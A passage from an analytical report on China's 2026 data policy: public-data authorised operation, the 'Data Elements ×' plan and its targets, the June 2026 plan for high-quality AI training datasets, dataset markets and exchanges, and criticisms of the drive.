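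Officials cite the competitive selection, the five-year limit and the ban on redevelopment as safeguards. The price caps are also meant to prevent monopoly profits, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and the NDA promised in August 2026 to supervise disclosure more closely. China National Radio reports that the national group presents itself as building the market, with no wish to replace it. These are reasonable protections against high prices, but they do less to prevent slow service or a refusal to supply, and an agreement can be renewed. The separation between regulator and operator is also weak. Chen Ronghui ran Fujian's data group before joining the NDA, presented the NDA's plans for authorised operation in August, and became the national group's general manager in October.

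A second complaint is that users pay for data that taxpayers have already funded. Officials reply that the fee pays for processing and that public-welfare uses are free. Cleaning and securing records costs money, and it seems fair for a company selling a commercial model to contribute. But the pricing notice also counts an operator's spending on obtaining public data as a cost. If an agency charges its operator for access, the operator can pass on the charge and add a profit margin. Officials could answer the complaint more fully by excluding that cost.

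Little public data is openly available, and the official reply is weakest on this point. 中国信息通信研究院 found that national ministries lag behind local governments. The ministries' data is spread across separate entry points, in different formats and with inconsistent standards for machine-readable reuse. It also reported that suppliers hesitate because incentives are unclear and the limits of security compliance are vague. Officials gain little when the data they release is used well, but may be blamed for a leak. Authorised operation could make this worse, since an agency with a paying operator has a reason to keep its best data off the free portal. The 2024 opinions tell agencies to keep their open-data catalogues up to date, but set no minimum for what they must release.

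## Training datasets: the "Data Elements ×" plan and the 2026 dataset drive

Besides public records, AI developers want training data held by factories, hospitals, publishers and transport companies, and two plans are meant to bring that data into use. The "Data Elements ×" plan for 2024–2026 promotes the use of data across the economy, with AI training as a minor theme. The dataset plan of June 2026 is almost entirely about AI.

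### Multiplication through reuse

The multiplication sign refers to the idea that data can multiply what labour, capital and other inputs produce. The National Data Administration's *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"* (2024), which 16 other bodies co-signed, bases this idea on data being cheap to reuse and bringing returns that rise with scale.

The "Data Elements ×" plan is based on the idea that data companies collect for their own purposes can also benefit other industries. For example, coach operators, hauliers of dangerous goods and online freight platforms already record how their vehicles move. One of the plan's transport clauses would combine these records into datasets on driving behaviour and accidents. Lenders could use these datasets to set loan terms, insurers to price policies and used-vehicle buyers to check a lorry's history.

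The plan covers 12 sectors: manufacturing, agriculture, commerce, transport, finance, science and technology, culture and tourism, health care, emergency management, weather services, city governance and green development. Under science, it proposes to mine research data and literature, "build high-quality corpora and basic scientific datasets", and support the training of large AI models. Under culture, it would link the data centres of cultural institutions and encourage "cultural large models through market-based mechanisms". Leading transport companies are to build and reuse high-quality datasets. These clauses include no quantities and no terms for developers' access to the data.

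### Targets and results

The plan set three numerical targets for the end of 2026. The latest official results come from a June 2026 briefing by Luan Jie, an NDA official, which Xinhua reported in *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026).

| Target for the end of 2026 | Official result by June 2026 | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 300 model uses of data | 760 uses identified and 417 cases released | Partly: they can read the cases, but the NDA decides what qualifies |
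| Data industry growth above 20 percent a year | No growth rate reported | No |
| Data trading doubled | Value of deals in companies' data products up 39.8 percent in 2025 | Hardly: most deals are private |

The NDA has clearly passed the first target, but it chose both the target and the examples that count towards it. The total also doesn't show how many of the 760 uses are still running. 中国信息通信研究院, a state research institute, warned in 2025 that earlier digitalisation drives had left behind "zombie applications" that nobody used.

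Doubling trade in three years requires growth of about 26 percent a year, so the 39.8 percent growth in 2025 was well above that rate. But the 2025 figure covers companies' data products and services, which may be narrower than the "data trades" in the target. The plan also gives no starting value.

Officials have also cited individual successes. According to Xinhua's *Data-powered development gains steam in China* (2025), some crop-growing companies raised yields by 5.5 percent by using data to adjust fertiliser, and some leading manufacturers cut their development, purchasing and delivery times by more than 30 percent. These are selected cases with no comparison group, so they show that data can help a company but not how much the plan has helped the economy.

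The NDA is preparing a second three-year round and a central document on a national data market, 证券时报 reported on 3 November 2026.

### The June 2026 dataset plan

The NDA published its dataset plan on 8 June. The final text, carried by Yicai, defines a high-quality industry dataset as industry data that has been collected and processed, that developers can use directly to develop and train AI models, and that effectively improves the models' performance. The last condition is the hardest to verify, because a dataset's effect depends on the model, the task and everything else in the model's training.

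The plan consists of six initiatives, listed here under the English names in People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions to Accelerate the Development* (2026):

- **Strengthening foundations and expanding capacity:** build datasets in 19 established fields, from scientific research to social credit, and five newer ones, including self-driving vehicles and robots.
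- **Tackling annotation bottlenecks:** improve data labelling and train more people to do it.
- **Improving quality and efficiency:** write national standards, generate synthetic data where real examples are scarce, and have every region accept the result of a single quality test.
- **Enabling industrial applications:** create a "data flywheel", in which a model in use generates data that improves its next version.
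- **Enhancing management services:** run a national catalogue of datasets and settle the rules on rights and ethics.
- **Unlocking data value:** help owners sell datasets, borrow against them or exchange them for shares.

The goals for the end of 2028 are "a batch" of tested datasets in key fields, along with typical uses, innovative data companies, and new tools and standards. None of these goals is quantified, so almost any outcome could count as success. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) presents the plan as China's answer to a worldwide shortage of training data. Jiang calls the plan a draft, but the NDA had already sent the final version to provincial data authorities and told them to carry it out.

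**Labelling** means adding the information a model is supposed to learn, such as the outline of a tumour on a scan. The plan would move the work from mostly human labelling to a mix of people and software. A model might label data for a person to correct, or check labels a person has added. The plan also proposes certifying experts to label specialised material. People's Daily reported that officials at a meeting in Xiamen in November 2026 described a shift from simple tags to labelling whole processes. For example, a doctor might record each step towards a diagnosis as well as the name of the disease.

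Much of the plan concerns AI agents and robots. For agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, it calls for knowledge bases and for data on planning, long chains of reasoning and decisions. Robots need recordings of real machines sensing their surroundings, moving and handling objects, supplemented by simulation. Developers cannot scrape much of this data from the web, because someone has to, for example, operate a robot arm and record the result. State support could therefore make more of a difference here than for ordinary text.

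**Payment by token.** The plan proposes trading data by the token and building a pricing system on that unit. Charging for each use seems better suited to retrieval, where a system can log every passage a model looks up, than to training, where it is much harder to trace an answer back to one document among billions. Pricing by volume alone would also make a page of advertising cost as much as a page of expert diagnosis, so buyers would still have to judge quality separately.

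### What the petabytes contain

China had more than 100,000 high-quality datasets by the end of 2025, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个* (2026). By the end of June 2026 it had about 120,000, with a total volume of more than 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). The volume had grown by more than 60 percent in three months. IT之家's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超 12.6 万个，总体量超 1815PB* (2026) gives the August figures as more than 126,000 datasets and 1,815 petabytes. All these figures come from the NDA.

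A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, so the 120,000 Chinese datasets in June held an average of about 13 terabytes each. That is about 14 times the size of the Pile, a collection of about 0.9 terabytes of English text that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020 to train language models.

Very little of this can be text. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so 1,565 petabytes of text would come to roughly 370 million characters for every person in China. Most of the volume must be video, images, medical scans and sensor readings. An hour of high-definition video can fill several gigabytes, while a long novel fits into one or two megabytes.

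Even data of the right type that suited one generation of models may be of little use to the next. Lin Tao (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, cites an industry report on Chinese self-driving companies that switched to end-to-end models, in which one network turns camera images directly into driving decisions. The companies found that they could use only about 2 percent of the road-test data they had collected earlier.

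The NDA has tested few of the 120,000 datasets, so "high-quality" mostly describes what it expects of them rather than what it has confirmed. Yu Ying, a deputy head of the agency, said in July that its method combines checks on the data with a trial on a standard model. By then testers had covered 12 datasets with more than 45 million records, according to 东方财富网's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12万个* (2026). Builders may have run their own tests on others.

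Seven pilot cities had labelled more than 119 petabytes of data by the end of June and employed about 140,000 people in the work. *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个* (吴 and 刘, 2026) lists the cities as Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. The total is about 850 gigabytes per worker, far more text than anyone could read, so the material must be mostly images and recordings, or software must be doing much of the labelling. 每经网 reported that in August the NDA announced a new round of pilots in 32 cities.

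### How a developer gets a dataset

The national catalogue, which opened in April 2026, lists datasets while the data itself stays with its holders. At the end of June it had 1,433 entries, about 1 percent of the official total, and 578 verified suppliers and buyers. By late August it had more than 1,700 entries, according to 金融界's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026). The catalogue is new, and some datasets circulate outside it, but many of the other unlisted datasets probably belong to companies that built them for their own use and don't plan to sell them.

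Developers can buy datasets through data exchanges. The Beijing exchange had released about 300 high-quality datasets by early 2025. Exchanges review each product before listing it, a process Lin found cumbersome. One exchange required a compliance check before listing any product and a stated use before allowing any trade. Some required sellers to store their data with the exchange first, which made companies uneasy.

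Most buyers deal directly with the data holder. The NDA put data trading in 2024 at more than 160 billion yuan. Exchanges handled just over 30 billion of that, including deals that the parties only filed with them. A direct contract lets the developer specify the format, the labels and whether it may train on the data, but the seller may have a lot of market power. In December 2022 the market regulator found that CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, had abused its dominant position. In 2024 CNKI objected when the AI search company Metaso used its material without permission. Metaso said that it took only titles and abstracts and that this was fair use, but it stopped including CNKI's content.

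The June plan, like the November draft rules, also encourages developers to offer other data or models in exchange for datasets. A hospital might let a company train on scans it may lawfully share and receive a diagnostic model in return. This suits data holders who need AI more than a one-off payment, though both sides have to agree, before the model is trained, what it will be worth.

Open datasets are free, and Alibaba's ModelScope and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, among others, host many of them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology considers them suitable for basic AI tasks. For more specialised data, Lin proposes that researchers publish their databases after a period of exclusive use. An example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which relied on an open international database. Lin also notes that some North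 American research databases have restricted Chinese users, which makes domestic releases more valuable.

Holders who will not hand over their data can use trusted data spaces, which are shared systems where several parties use one another's data under agreed rules. Software verifies who is taking part, enforces limits on what each may do with the data, and records its use. For example, a carmaker and its suppliers could train a fault-detection model on their combined records without giving one another copies.

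The NDA opened a second round of trusted data space pilots on 19 November 2026. CCTV reported that this round puts more weight on AI training than the first, and that participants will try charging by token use or by results. Payment by results could solve part of the pricing problem, since buyers would pay more for data that helped. Technical limits are a bigger obstacle. Lin found that trusted data spaces use a lot of computing power, transfer data slowly and depend on common standards, and doubted that they could spread widely in the short term. They look more promising for adapting a model to one industry than for pretraining a large model.

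### What AI companies buy

Public evidence of purchases is limited. In May 2025 the NDA said that about 66 percent of leading companies across industries had bought data, but that figure includes any bank that pays for credit records. The clearest example from an AI company is iFlytek, which makes speech and language systems. Its 2024 accounts show that it added nearly 67.5 million yuan of purchased data, but they give no details of the suppliers. Among sellers, the training-data company Speechocean reports the book value of its image and video datasets. The satellite-data company Geovis listed products on five exchanges but recorded its data resources at zero, so its accounts don't show prices or sales.

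*2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a list from Beijing's economy and information technology bureau (北京市经济和信息化局), gives better evidence of what buyers want. It lists 65 datasets that unnamed organisations are looking for. Nineteen are medical and sixteen are for robots and world models, which predict how physical surroundings will change.

The requests are very specific. One buyer wants 30,000 hours of dialect speech, covering Wenzhou and Wuhan. Another wants university-level science questions that a chosen model answers correctly no more than 45 percent of the time, because easier ones would teach it little. A third wants fight scenes with real contact that show muscles deforming and sweat flying. Several robot datasets must be recorded in real workplaces, with synchronized video, movement and touch data.

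The list still includes ordinary text. One request covers books, journal articles, exam questions and medical records for pretraining general models, and another is for text in eight languages, including Arabic, Czech and Vietnamese. But most entries are for material that nobody has yet recorded or labelled in the required form. A list of requests is weaker evidence of demand than a list of sales, because asking takes little effort, but it is far more useful than the national total in petabytes.

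### Criticisms of the dataset drive

Data exchanges handle less than a fifth of the trade by value, although local governments have been setting them up for years. This is only partly a failure, because datasets differ so much in content, format and permitted use that buyers and sellers usually need to negotiate, and a direct contract is a sensible way to do that. The bigger problem is that prices are not public, so neither a small developer buying data nor a hospital selling its archive can tell what a fair price would be. The exchanges would help more by publishing prices and standard terms than by trying to handle every deal.

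Duplication is a more serious risk. The April draft of the dataset plan warned regions against rushing into labelling zones and against "homogenized, low-level redundant construction", in CSET's translation. The NDA dropped the warning from the final text, then announced pilots in 32 cities less than three months later. *Industrial Data Foundation to Boost AI-powered Manufacturing* (Tang, 2026) describes the industry ministry's own programme for manufacturing datasets, and the state-assets regulator has another for central state-owned companies. Some local governments also subsidise datasets. If officials reward the number of datasets, companies have a reason to relabel old files or split one collection into several. Common standards and the nationwide quality test should help, provided testing expands well beyond 12 datasets.

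Lin's study, which predates the June plan by more than a year, makes the broader argument that China's training data is scarce, low in quality and scattered. Lin attributes this to business conditions as much as to regulation. Training data is often made for one task and is hard to reuse, which limits the multiplier effect that the "Data Elements ×" plan relies on. Start-ups under pressure from investors want quick income, and large platforms prefer safe projects, so neither invests enough in basic data. Lin compares local public-data schemes to toll stations on one motorway, each run by a different operator. The study draws on industry reports and examples and does not measure the shortage, but the Beijing list supports its point about data made for particular tasks.

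The NDA now describes the problem in similar terms. According to the Xiamen meeting, model companies used to ask whether data existed and now ask whether there is enough high-quality data of the right kind. The NDA's figures don't establish that the problem of quantity is solved, because they don't separate text from video or usable data from archives. The scarcity Lin describes is compatible with the NDA's 1,815 petabytes, since a robotics company can have access to a vast store of factory video and still have no recording of a hand fitting the part its robot must learn to fit.
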